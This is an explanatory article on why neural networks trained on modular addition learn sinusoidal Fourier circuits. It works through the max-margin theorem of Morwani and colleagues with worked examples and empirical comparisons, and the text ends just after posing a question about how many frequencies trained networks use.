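# Margin maximisation and the circuits neural networks learn for modular arithmetic

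## What is the task, and what does it mean to maximise a margin?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p−1, the answer is the remainder when a+b is divided by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12. Five hours after 9 o'clock, the hour hand points to 2, because 14 divided by 12 leaves remainder 2. Since 2022 the task has been a standard test case for studying neural networks, because the rule is simple and exact, and a network that carries it out can be small enough for researchers to inspect every weight.

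A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, usually by gradient descent, to lower the loss, a measure of error. When small networks are trained on modular addition, their weights come to trace sine and cosine waves instead of storing a table of answers. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved a result that may explain this. For one type of network and one measure of weight size, the weights that maximise the margin, which measures how strongly the network separates right answers from wrong ones, must be waves of this kind.

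### The task and the quadratic network

If p = 5, then 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, so the answer for the pair (3, 4) is 2. There are 25 pairs and five possible answers. Throughout, p is a prime greater than 2, except in cases that use a specific composite number, such as 12.

The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. With p = 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Any two one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so nothing in the input shows that 3 is next to 4. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which introduced tasks of this kind, described the inputs as symbols without internal structure and compared the task to filling in a Sudoku. The network outputs p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer, and predicts the candidate with the highest logit.

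Most of the theory concerns a quadratic network with a single hidden layer. Each neuron in that layer has three lists of p weights, u, v and w. On the input (a, b) a neuron adds u(a) to v(b), squares the sum, and multiplies the result by w(c) to get its contribution to the logit for c. The whole network adds up these contributions:

logit(c) = Σ (u(a) + v(b))² w(c), summed over the neurons.

A neuron therefore has 3p weights and no bias terms (constants added regardless of the input). The square lets the two inputs interact. It expands to u(a)² + 2u(a)v(b) + v(b)², where only the middle term depends on both inputs.

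Many different weight settings make such a network correct on every pair. One of them is a lookup table, which Morwani and colleagues construct with two neurons for each pair. For the pair (3, 4) with p = 5, both neurons have u equal to 1 at position 3 and 0 elsewhere. The first neuron has v equal to 1 at position 4 and w equal to 1/4 at position 2. The second has v equal to −1 and w equal to −1/4 at those positions. On the input (3, 4), the logit for 2 receives (1+1)²/4 − (1−1)²/4 = 1 from these two neurons. On (3, 0) it receives 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and their contributions also sum to 0 on every other pair. The full network stores the entire table with 2p² neurons. The same construction could store any table, because it doesn't use the fact that the entries are sums. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, counts p^(p²) possible tables, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ for p = 5.

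Trained networks look different from a lookup table. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and found that it converted its inputs to sines and cosines and combined them with trigonometric identities. Gromov found periodic weights in quadratic networks, and Morwani and colleagues found them in two kinds of one-hidden-layer network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, describes the addition algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. This work settles what the networks compute, but not why training arrives at sinusoids when a lookup table would give the same answers.

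### Sinusoids and the discrete Fourier transform

A sinusoid on the numbers 0 to p−1 is the list of values cos(2πkx/p + phase) for x = 0, 1, …, p−1. The whole number k is its frequency, the number of full waves that fit into the list. The phase shifts the wave sideways. Because x is always a whole number, a wave of frequency p−k is the same as a wave of frequency k with the sign of the phase reversed, so the two count as one frequency. That leaves (p−1)/2 non-zero frequencies, which is 2 for p = 5 and 56 for p = 113.

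The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a list contains. For a list v it computes

v̂(j) = Σ v(x) e^(−2πijx/p), summed over x from 0 to p−1.

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine of frequency j, where i is the square root of −1. The sum is large when v rises and falls at that frequency, and zero when v has no component at that frequency.

For example, let p = 5 and v(x) = cos(2πx/5), which gives the list (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309). At j = 0 the transform is the sum of the entries, which is 0. At j = 1 the sine part cancels by symmetry and the cosine part is the sum of the squared entries, 1 + 0.095 + 0.655 + 0.655 + 0.095 = 2.5. At j = 2 the products are 1, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which sum to 0. The values at j = 3 and j = 4 repeat those at 2 and 1, so all the list's strength is at frequency 1. The one-hot list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) is the opposite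 extreme, since its transform equals 1 at every j. Each weight list in the lookup-table network is a multiple of a one-hot list, so its strength is spread evenly across all frequencies.

The transform also preserves size, up to a factor of p. The squared entries of a list add up to 1/p times the sum of the squared magnitudes of its transform. In the example, both sides equal 2.5, since (2.5² + 2.5²)/5 = 2.5. Limiting the size of the weights is therefore the same as limiting the size of their Fourier transforms.

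Sinusoids suit modular addition because, for any non-zero frequency k, cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) is largest only when c is the correct answer. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that p divides k(a+b−c). Since p is prime and does not divide k, it must divide a+b−c, so c is the remainder when a+b is divided by p. This argument fails when p is composite. For example, with p = 12 and k = 4, an answer that is wrong by 3 also gives a whole turn and ties with the correct one.

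The values below are for a = 3, b = 4 and p = 5, where the correct answer is 2.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but by only 0.69. When the two waves are added, they reinforce each other at c = 2 and partly cancel everywhere else, which raises the lead to 2.5. The lead from a single frequency also shrinks quickly as p grows. At p = 113, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. Averaging the waves at all p frequencies, including the constant wave at frequency 0, gives exactly 1 at the correct answer and 0 at every other. Zhao (2026) writes the whole addition table this way in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

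A quadratic network can produce these cosines from sinusoidal weights, as Gromov showed with an explicit construction. Suppose a neuron's three lists are all cosines of the same frequency k. Squaring the sum of the first two gives

(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β + cos(α+β) + cos(α−β),

where α is 2πka/p plus the phase of u, and β is 2πkb/p plus the phase of v. The term cos(α+β) contains the sum a+b. Multiplying it by the cosine w(c) yields, among other things, ½ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) plus a leftover phase. That leftover disappears when the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. The unwanted terms keep phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they tend to cancel when the network has many neurons. Gromov chose the phases at random subject to this one constraint, and the construction becomes more accurate as the network widens. A network that computes modular addition from sinusoids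 of its inputs, in this way or a related one, is a Fourier circuit.

### Homogeneity, norms and the margin

The lookup-table network and a good Fourier circuit both answer every question correctly, so they have the same accuracy. We can still rank them by margin, which measures how far a network's score for the correct answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one, relative to the size of its weights.

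Doubling every weight in a quadratic network multiplies every logit by eight, because the sum u(a)+v(b) doubles, its square grows fourfold, and the multiplication by w(c) adds another factor of two. In general, scaling all weights by α multiplies the outputs by α^ν, where ν is the network's degree of homogeneity, and for the quadratic network ν = 3. Many networks replace the square with the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its output scales in proportion to its input. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, point out that a ReLU network without biases has a degree equal to its number of weight layers, which gives ν = 2 with one hidden layer. If the activation is the k-th power, the degree is k+1, as *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) notes for networks that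 add more than two numbers.

Scaling up the weights doesn't change any prediction, but it increases every margin. To compare networks, we therefore have to fix the total size of their weights. The most common measure of size is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Morwani and colleagues use a variant, the L2,3 norm. They compute the L2 norm of each neuron's weights (u, v and w together), add up the cubes of these norms, and take the cube root of the total. For a network of two neurons with norms 3 and 4, the L2 norm is √(9+16) = 5 and the L2,3 norm is the cube root of 27+64, about 4.5.

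*Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) calls L2,3 the natural norm for quadratic activations, in the same sense that L2 is natural for ReLUs. If we replace one neuron of norm n with eight copies at half the size, each copy contributes an eighth of the original output, so the logits stay the same. The sum of cubes also stays the same, because 8 × (n/2)³ = n³, but the sum of squares doubles, because 8 × (n/2)² = 2n². Splitting the neuron therefore leaves the L2,3 norm unchanged but increases the L2 norm. In a ReLU network with ν = 2, the L2 norm is the one that stays unchanged when a neuron is split into smaller copies that preserve its output. The choice of norm can therefore affect which network has the largest margin.

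For each input, we subtract the highest logit among the wrong answers from the logit of the correct answer. The smallest such difference over all inputs is the unnormalised margin, which is positive exactly when the network is right on every input. The margin is the value of this quantity after the weights are rescaled to norm 1. It equals the unnormalised margin divided by the original norm of the weights to the power ν.

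Suppose one quadratic network has L2,3 norm 2 and an unnormalised margin of 4, while another has norm 3 and an unnormalised margin of 9. When both are scaled to norm 1, the first has margin 4/2³ = 0.5 and the second has margin 9/3³ ≈ 0.33, so the first is better by this standard. A max-margin network has the largest margin, γ*, that any weights of norm 1 can attain.

The same networks can also be found by fixing the unnormalised margin and minimising the norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) treats the equivalence of the two problems as known, and the proof is brief. Multiplying all the weights of a max-margin network of norm 1 by s gives a network with norm s and unnormalised margin s^ν γ*. This margin reaches 1 when s = γ*^(−1/ν), so a norm of γ*^(−1/ν) is enough. No smaller norm is enough, because if a network of norm N has an unnormalised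 margin of at least 1, dividing its weights by N gives a network of norm 1 with margin at least N^(−ν). That margin cannot exceed γ*, so N is at least γ*^(−1/ν).

The norm needed for an unnormalised margin of 1, or "margin 1" for short, is therefore γ*^(−1/ν). The same formula gives the norm a given network needs, with its own normalised margin in place of γ*. In the example above, the networks with margins 0.5 and 0.33 need norms of 1.26 and 1.44. For quadratic networks the exponent is −1/3, so large differences in margin become much smaller differences in norm. A network with eight times the margin needs half the norm. The equivalence also links the margin to simplicity, because a network with the largest normalised margin can reach margin 1 with the smallest weight norm.

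### Weight decay and the theorem of Wei and colleagues

Ordinary training affects the margin through the loss, without ever computing the margin itself. For tasks with several possible answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which converts the logits into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. If the correct logit exceeds every wrong one by at least g, the cross-entropy on that input is at most log(1 + (p−1)e^(−g)). This bound falls towards zero as g grows but never reaches it, so a network that is already right on every training example can always reduce its loss further by scaling up its weights.

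Weight decay works against that growth by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding λ times the squared L2 norm to the loss, where λ is a constant. The equivalence is not exact for AdamW, an optimiser common in these experiments, because it applies the shrinkage separately from the gradient. The theory allows a more general penalty, λ times any norm raised to any positive power r. In their experiments on quadratic networks with p = 71, Morwani and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 and penalised the L2,3 norm, which is the norm in their theorem, rather than the L2 norm of standard weight decay.

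Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Regularization Matters* that as the penalty strength λ goes to zero, the margin of a global minimiser of the penalised loss tends to γ*, the largest margin attainable on the training examples. A global minimiser is a set of weights that makes the cross-entropy plus the penalty as low as possible. The result holds for any norm and any network whose output is homogeneous and varies continuously with its weights, provided the network can classify all the training examples correctly.

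The proof relies on the cross-entropy behaving roughly like e^(−N^ν γ) for large weights, where N is the norm and γ the margin. As λ shrinks, the penalty matters less and the norm of the minimiser grows without limit. A max-margin network scaled to the same norm N has the same penalty as the minimiser, so the minimiser's cross-entropy must be at least as low. With n training examples and p possible answers, this means the minimiser's margin is below γ* by at most about log(n(p−1))/N^ν, which tends to zero as N grows.

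For p = 71 with all 5,041 pairs in the training set, the logarithm is about 12.8, so a quadratic network of norm N has a margin within roughly 12.8/N³ of the maximum. The formula of Morwani and colleagues gives a maximum L2,3 margin of only about 0.0005, so the norm must be well above 30 for this bound to guarantee much. The bound is worst-case, and actual minimisers may be closer to the maximum.

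The limit also constrains the weights, because the margin varies continuously over the closed and bounded set of weight settings with norm 1. If the rescaled minimisers converge to some set of weights as λ goes to zero, those weights have margin γ* and form a max-margin network, so they have any property that all max-margin networks share, such as being sinusoidal. The guarantee for approximate minimisers is much weaker. Wei and colleagues show that for a suitably small λ, a network whose penalised loss is within a factor of two of the minimum has a margin of at least a fixed fraction of γ*. That fraction includes a factor of one tenth, and a network with a tenth of the largest margin need not resemble a max-margin network.

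A larger gap is that the theorem concerns global minimisers and does not establish that gradient descent finds them. The penalised loss of a neural network is not convex, and training can stop at points well above the minimum. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches the global minimum for networks of infinite width and degree 2, but this does not cover the quadratic network, which has degree 3. Lyu and Li studied gradient descent without any penalty and proved convergence only to points that satisfy first-order conditions for the largest margin. According to *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021), such points need not even be locally optimal.

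### Grokking

Much of the interest in modular addition began with grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. Power and colleagues named the phenomenon. In their best-known run, a small transformer trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached near-perfect accuracy on that half in under a thousand steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely changed until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million.

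Weight decay seems to aid grokking strongly without being required for it, though its exact role depends on the setting. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the amount of data a network needed, compared with most other interventions they tried. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their transformers without regularisation (weight decay or a similar restraint). But Gromov saw it in quadratic networks trained with a squared-error loss and no regularisation, and Power and colleagues saw it in a division run without weight decay.

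Grokking experiments train on only part of the table. Nanda and colleagues, for instance, used 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. Morwani and colleagues define the margin over every pair and also train on every pair. This leaves no unseen examples, so delayed generalisation cannot occur, yet the weights still become sinusoids. The form of the circuit therefore needs an explanation that does not depend on delayed generalisation.

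## Why is the largest-margin network for modular addition made of sinusoids?

Morwani and colleagues found such an explanation based on the margin. It is Theorem 7 of their paper, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

### The theorem

Take a prime p greater than 2 and a quadratic network with at least 4(p−1) neurons. The largest margin at L2,3 norm 1, taken over all p² input pairs, is

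γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1)).

Any network with this margin has four properties:

- Each neuron has a single non-zero frequency k, which its lists u, v and w share.
- The three lists have the same amplitude λ, so that u(a) = λ cos(2πka/p + θu), v(b) = λ cos(2πkb/p + θv) and w(c) = λ cos(2πkc/p + θw).
- The phases satisfy θu + θv = θw.
- Each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron.

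The amplitude λ can differ from neuron to neuron, and spare neurons can have all their weights at zero.

For p = 13, √13 × 12 is about 43.27 and √(2/27) is about 0.2722, so the largest margin is about 0.2722/43.27, or 0.00629. For p = 71, √71 × 70 is about 589.8, so the largest margin is about 0.000461. The table gives the same calculation for other primes used in experiments.

| p | Non-zero frequencies | 4(p−1) neurons | Largest margin |
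|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 0.0304 |
| 13 | 6 | 48 | 0.00629 |
| 23 | 11 | 88 | 0.00258 |
| 71 | 35 | 280 | 0.000461 |
| 113 | 56 | 448 | 0.000229 |

The margins are small because a total norm of 1 has to cover more weights and more answers as p grows. They are useful for comparing networks with the same p, but a low margin at p = 113 does not mean that a network is unreliable.

The width condition ensures that there are enough neurons to build a network that attains γ*. Wei and colleagues showed for ReLU networks that the largest margin never falls as the network widens, because a wider network computes the same function as a narrower one when the shared weights match and the extra weights are zero. The same reasoning applies to quadratic networks. For modular addition, the largest margin reaches its maximum with 4(p−1) neurons or fewer.

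### A certificate for the maximum

The proof starts from an upper bound on the margin, because checking every possible network is impossible. The lead on an input is the correct logit minus the highest wrong logit, and the margin of a network of norm 1 is its smallest lead on any input. The smallest lead is at most the average lead, so if no network of norm 1 has an average lead above some number B, no network has a margin above B. A network of norm 1 with a lead of exactly B on every input would therefore have the largest possible margin.

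Suppose there are only two inputs and no network of norm 1 has an average lead above 2. A network with leads of 3 and 1 reaches this average, but its margin is only 1. A network with leads of 2 and 2 has a margin of 2, the largest possible at that norm.

The average can weight inputs unequally, and Morwani and colleagues state the method for any probability distribution over the inputs. They look for a network of norm 1 and a distribution such that no other network of norm 1 has a higher average lead under that distribution, and no other distribution gives that network a lower average lead. Finding such a pair proves that the network has the largest margin. In game theory, the pair is an equilibrium between a player who chooses the network and an opponent who chooses the distribution.

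For modular addition, the distribution is uniform over all p² pairs. Symmetry suggests this choice, because adding 1 to both a and the answer leaves the addition table unchanged, so no pair is special. The remaining step is to find a network with the highest possible average lead under the uniform distribution and the same lead on every input. If all the leads are equal, every distribution gives the same average, so the opponent cannot improve on the uniform one.

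### From the network to a single neuron

The lead is hard to maximise because which wrong logit is highest depends on all the neurons together, so we cannot optimise them one at a time. Morwani and colleagues therefore replace the highest wrong logit with the average of the p−1 wrong logits. An average never exceeds its largest term, so this change never lowers the lead, and any upper bound on the new quantity also holds for the original.

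The new quantity is a sum over neurons, because each logit is a sum over neurons and averaging preserves sums. Each neuron therefore has a score, equal to its average contribution to the correct logit minus its average contribution to the wrong ones.

Like the logits, the score has degree 3, so a neuron of norm n scores n³ times what it would score at norm 1. If B is the highest score for a neuron of norm 1, the whole network scores at most B times the sum of its neurons' cubed norms. The L2,3 norm is the cube root of this sum, so a network of L2,3 norm 1 scores at most B, whatever its width. It reaches B only if every neuron with non-zero weights would score B when rescaled to norm 1.

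The bound is the same however the norm is divided among these optimal neurons. This freedom is essential because one neuron cannot solve the task. On every input, a quadratic neuron multiplies the same list w by a square, which is never negative. Its highest logit is therefore always on the same answer, except when the square is zero and all the answers tie. A neuron can have an excellent average score and still be wrong on most inputs.

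### The objective in Fourier space

To find B, we need the score of a single neuron averaged over all pairs (a, b). The neuron adds (u(a)² + 2u(a)v(b) + v(b)²) w(c) to the logit for c. The two squared terms don't affect this average. If we fix a and let b take every value, the correct answer also takes every value, so u(a)² w(c) averages to u(a)² times the mean of w. The average is the same for an answer that is wrong by any fixed amount, so the u(a)² term adds nothing to the difference between right and wrong answers. The v(b)² term cancels in the same way when we fix b and vary a.

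This leaves 2u(a)v(b)w(c). We can now write each list as a combination of waves, using the discrete Fourier transform. At the correct answer, w(a+b) contains waves in a and waves in b, which multiply the waves in u(a) and v(b). A product of two waves in a averages to zero over the p values of a unless their frequencies cancel, and the same holds for b. Only terms in which all three lists have the same frequency survive. Morwani and colleagues obtain

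score = 2/((p−1)p²) × Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over j from 1 to p−1.

Here û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of the three lists, and −j stands for p−j. Frequency 0 is missing because a constant wave adds the same amount to the scores of right and wrong answers.

The formula rules out several kinds of neuron. If u has only frequency 3 and v has only frequency 5, every product in the sum is zero, so the neuron's score is zero however large its weights. More generally, weight at a given frequency adds nothing to the score unless all the lists contain that frequency.

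Each û(j) is a complex number with a magnitude |û(j)| and a phase θu(j). Because the weights are real numbers, the terms at j and −j are complex conjugates, and their imaginary parts cancel when we add them. The score becomes

4/((p−1)p²) × Σ |û(j)| |v̂(j)| |ŵ(j)| cos(θu(j) + θv(j) − θw(j)), summed over j from 1 to (p−1)/2.

The norm depends only on the magnitudes, so changing the phases does not change it. The best choice of phases makes every cosine equal to 1, which requires the theorem's phase rule, θu(j) + θv(j) = θw(j), wherever the magnitudes are not zero.

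### Why one frequency is best

It remains to distribute a fixed norm over the three lists and the frequencies. The Fourier transform multiplies the squared norm by p, so the squared magnitudes of a norm-1 neuron's Fourier coefficients add up to p over all three lists. Half of this total, p/2, is at frequencies 1 to (p−1)/2, and the other half is at their mirror images. Let z(j) = |û(j)|² + |v̂(j)|² + |ŵ(j)|² be the amount at frequency j.

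Within one frequency, splitting z(j) equally among the three lists is best. By the inequality between the quadratic and geometric means, the product of the magnitudes is at most (z(j)/3)^(3/2), and it reaches this value only when the magnitudes are equal. If u had half of z(j) and v and w had a quarter each, the product would be about 8% lower.

Across frequencies, concentration is best. The score is now at most a constant times Σ z(j)^(3/2). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

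Σ z(j)^(3/2) ≤ √(Σ z(j)²) × √(Σ z(j)).

For a fixed total, the sum of z(j)² is largest when the whole total is at one frequency. The right-hand side then equals (p/2)^(3/2), and no other distribution attains this value.

For a given norm, a neuron scores highest when it uses a single frequency, because the score grows faster than the squared norm. Doubling the squared norm at one frequency multiplies its contribution by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, whereas using the extra squared norm to add an equal contribution at a second frequency only doubles the total. A neuron that divides its squared norm evenly between two frequencies scores 71% as much as a single-frequency neuron of the same norm. At p = 71, a neuron that divides it evenly among all 35 non-zero frequencies scores only 17% as much.

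Setting each squared magnitude to p/6 at a single frequency gives the best score:

B = 4/((p−1)p²) × (p/6)^(3/2) = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1)).

We can check this for p = 13 without the Fourier transform. A sinusoidal neuron of norm 1 has amplitude √(2/39), or about 0.2265, in each list. If the phases satisfy the rule, the product of its three cosines at the correct answer averages 1/4 over all pairs. Its average contribution to the correct logit is therefore 2 × 0.2265³ × 1/4, or about 0.00581. Since w sums to zero, its contributions to the 12 wrong logits average −0.00581/12, or about −0.00048. The difference between the two averages is 0.00629, which matches the theorem.

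A related calculation in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) shows that, from almost every starting point, gradient ascent leads each fixed-norm neuron in a quadratic network to a single frequency.

### Eight neurons for each frequency

No network of norm 1 can have a margin above B. To show that a network can reach this bound, Morwani and colleagues construct one from optimal neurons, with eight for each frequency. Its margin is B on every input.

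Write α, β and κ for the angles 2πka/p, 2πkb/p and 2πkc/p. The aim is to produce cos(α+β−κ), which is largest at the correct answer. Trigonometric identities expand it into four products:

cos(α+β−κ) = cos α cos β cos κ − sin α sin β cos κ + sin α cos β sin κ + cos α sin β sin κ.

A quadratic neuron computes squares, but two of them together can compute a product. For cos α cos β cos κ, one neuron has u = cos α, v = cos β and w = cos κ. The other has the same u but reverses the signs of v and w. Their sum is

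(cos α + cos β)² cos κ − (cos α − cos β)² cos κ = 4 cos α cos β cos κ.

The terms cos² α and cos² β occur in both squares and cancel.

For a = 3, b = 4 and p = 5 at frequency 1, the correct answer is 2, and the cosines of α, β and κ are −0.809, 0.309 and −0.809. One neuron contributes (−0.5)² × (−0.809) = −0.202 to the logit for 2, and another contributes (−1.118)² × 0.809 = 1.011. They add up to 0.809, which is four times the product of the three cosines. Three more pairs produce the other terms of the identity and contribute 1.809, −0.427 and 1.809. The total for all eight neurons is 4, which is four times cos(0).

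All eight neurons in these pairs satisfy the phase rule, so each has the best possible direction. A sine is a cosine with a phase of −π/2, and reversing a sign adds π to the phase. In the pair above, the phases (θu, θv, θw) are (0, 0, 0) and (0, π, π).

One group of eight gives the correct answer the highest score at every input, but some wrong answers come closer than others. The network therefore includes a group for each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies, with equal amplitudes, which makes 4(p−1) neurons in total. Apart from a common scale factor, the logit for c is now

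Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), summed over k from 1 to (p−1)/2.

At the correct answer, each of the (p−1)/2 cosines is 1, so they sum to (p−1)/2. At any wrong answer, the cosines for all p frequencies, from 0 to p−1, would sum to 0. Frequency 0 contributes 1, so leaving it out gives −1, and counting each mirror-image pair only once halves this to −1/2. The correct answer therefore leads every wrong answer by (p−1)/2 + 1/2 = p/2 on every input. Because all wrong answers tie, their average logit equals their highest, so replacing the highest with the average earlier in the proof does not change the lead for this network.

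The paper's appendix prints 0 instead of −1/2 for the wrong answers. This doesn't affect the proof, which only requires that the wrong answers tie and that every input has the same lead. The corrected value also agrees with the formula for γ*. With 48 neurons at p = 13 and the L2,3 norm scaled to 1, each amplitude is about 0.0623. The scale factor is 4 × 0.0623³, or about 0.00097, so a lead of 13/2 gives a margin of 0.00629. Using the printed 0 would reduce the lead to 12/2 and the margin to 0.00581.

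### Why other max-margin networks have the same form

The construction is one of many max-margin networks. We can get others, for example, by shifting the phases of a group of eight neurons together or by splitting a neuron into smaller copies. The theorem covers all of these networks, because any network with margin γ* must satisfy each inequality in the proof as an equality.

Suppose a network of norm 1 has margin γ*. Its average lead is at least γ*, and its average lead over the mean wrong answer is at least as large. But this last quantity cannot exceed B, which equals γ*, so all three are equal. Every neuron with non-zero weights must then have the best possible direction, with one frequency, equal amplitudes and aligned phases. The network must also have the same lead on every input, and all wrong answers must tie on each input. These ties require the network to use every non-zero frequency,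 because an output that is equal across all wrong answers and higher on the right one contains them all.

The same inequalities constrain networks whose margin is slightly below the maximum. Let f be the share of a neuron's squared norm at its strongest frequency. The neuron's score at norm 1 is then at most √f times B. If a network of norm 1 has a margin of 0.99γ*, the average of √f over its neurons, weighted by the cube of each neuron's norm, must be at least 0.99. The weighted average of f is then at least 0.98. For a margin of 0.9γ*, it is at least 0.81.

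These figures are calculated from the steps of the proof, and Morwani and colleagues do not state them. They show that quadratic networks close to the maximum L2,3 margin must be close to sinusoidal, at least in their larger neurons. Small neurons can have almost any shape because they hardly affect the average.

### Gromov's earlier solution

Earlier in 2023, Gromov published a construction that used neurons of this form, and Morwani and colleagues describe theirs as a special case of it.

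Gromov's random phases cancel the unwanted terms only approximately. In an example with p = 97, weak traces of them remain at inputs where 2a, 2b or a−b equals the candidate answer. The eight-neuron groups cancel these terms exactly, with a fixed number of neurons.

Gromov also compared the formula with networks trained by gradient descent or AdamW. In these networks, the difference θu + θv − θw clustered strongly around zero, and more tightly with AdamW. The trained networks reached full accuracy at smaller widths than the random-phase solution did. Gromov attributes this to training, which can adjust individual phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they would with random phases.

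A network with sinusoidal weights can therefore solve the task, but so can the lookup-table network, which doesn't use them. Among all quadratic networks of a given L2,3 norm, however, only sinusoidal ones have the largest margin (Theorem 7).

### Do trained networks match the theorem?

Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction with p = 71 and 500 neurons, well above the 280 the theorem requires. They trained on the full table with gradient descent for 40,000 steps. Because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the loss falls, they doubled the learning rate ten times during the first 10,000 steps, from 0.05 to 51.2. One network had squared activations and an L2,3 penalty, and another had ReLU activations and an L2 penalty.

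The margin of the quadratic network approached the theoretical maximum. Edelman and colleagues show the same result for p = 23. These are demanding tests because the theory fixes the maximum in advance, with no constant to fit. The margin of a network far from the global optimum would have fallen short of it.

Edelman and colleagues also used the Fourier transform of each neuron's input weights to measure how much of their power lay at the strongest frequency. At the start of training, the weights were random and their power was spread over many frequencies. By the end, the share at the strongest frequency was almost exactly 1 for all neurons in the quadratic network and clustered around 0.9 in the ReLU network. They note that the ReLU weights are periodic but not smooth, and suspect that the activation function is responsible. In both networks, the neurons were spread almost evenly across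 all the frequencies, with about 14 neurons per frequency.

The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU network, so its resemblance to the predicted form is an empirical finding. A similar pattern appeared in later experiments with more common training methods. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained ReLU networks of 512 neurons with AdamW on the full table for p = 23. Each neuron had a single dominant frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Their networks used the same weights for both inputs, so u and v had equal phases and the phase rule became 2θu = θw. The trained neurons followed this rule closely.

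Liu and Lu (2026) ran a harder test in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained ReLU networks on half of the table for p = 113, with many of the training labels replaced by random wrong answers. After training, they found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and kept only that frequency in the neuron's input and output weights. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the filtered network reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. The phases of the filtered weights also approximately obeyed θu + θv = θw.

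Liu and Lu also replaced the ReLU with a square in networks they had already trained. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. This suggests that the part of a ReLU network that does the addition is close to the quadratic solution, and that much of the remaining weight stores individual examples.

In *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of compositional arithmetic, the inputs to one neuron across all pairs of numbers closely match Gromov's formula at frequency 11. One neuron is weak evidence about a whole model, but the match shows that this form can occur inside a larger system.

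The product of Fourier components in the proof also appears in a theory of early training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) analysed two-layer networks with small initial weights and ordinary L2 weight decay. To a first approximation, the rate of change of û(j) is proportional to ŵ(j) times the complex conjugate of v̂(j), minus a term for weight decay. The equations for v and w have a similar form. Apart from the decay term, the approximate updates follow the direction in which the single-neuron score rises fastest.

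Wang and colleagues derive the importance of frequencies instead of assuming it. When the training set is the full addition table, the statistics that enter the gradient form matrices that shift a list cyclically. The waves of the Fourier transform are the vectors that all these matrices only rescale. The triple product therefore follows from the addition table and the leading quadratic term of the activation, and does not depend on the choice of the L2,3 norm.

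### Limits of the theorem

The proof relies on squared activations. Squaring produces the product 2u(a)v(b) and two terms that cancel on average, so the score has a simple form. ReLU has no equivalent expansion. Gromov found that sinusoidal weights also work with ReLU and other activations if the network is wide enough, but did not prove it, and these weights do not necessarily have the largest margin.

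The network must also have no biases. The definition of the margin requires every term in the logits to grow with the cube of the scale factor, and a bias added directly to the logits, for example, would not.

The result also requires the data to include the full table. The unmatched frequencies disappear from the score because the average runs over every value of a and b. If some pairs are missing, these cancellations are only approximate, and the network with the largest margin on the remaining pairs need not be exactly sinusoidal. It may also be wrong on the missing pairs, since they do not count towards its margin.

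Mohamadi, Li and colleagues study partial tables in *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization*. They use a different measure of size, the ℓ∞ norm, which is the magnitude of the largest weight. They prove that quadratic networks with the largest margin under this norm generalise from about p^(5/3) training pairs, up to logarithmic and constant factors, instead of all p². The guarantee concerns accuracy on unseen pairs and, unlike Theorem 7, does not describe the weights.

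The most important restriction in practice is the choice of norm. Standard weight decay penalises the L2 norm, and He and colleagues describe the L2,3 penalty as non-standard. The proof needs the L2,3 norm to bound the sum of cubed neuron norms and to let the optimal neurons share that total in any proportion. Under an L2 limit, the average score is highest when one neuron holds all the weight. That network cannot have the same lead on every input, so the certificate fails, and Theorem 7 does not determine which quadratic network has the largest L2 margin.

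## Why does the theorem need every frequency when many trained networks use only a few?

Under Theorem 7, a max-margin network must use all (p−1)/2 non-zero frequencies, which is 56 when p = 113. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained at that modulus used far fewer. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, put the number at three to eight.

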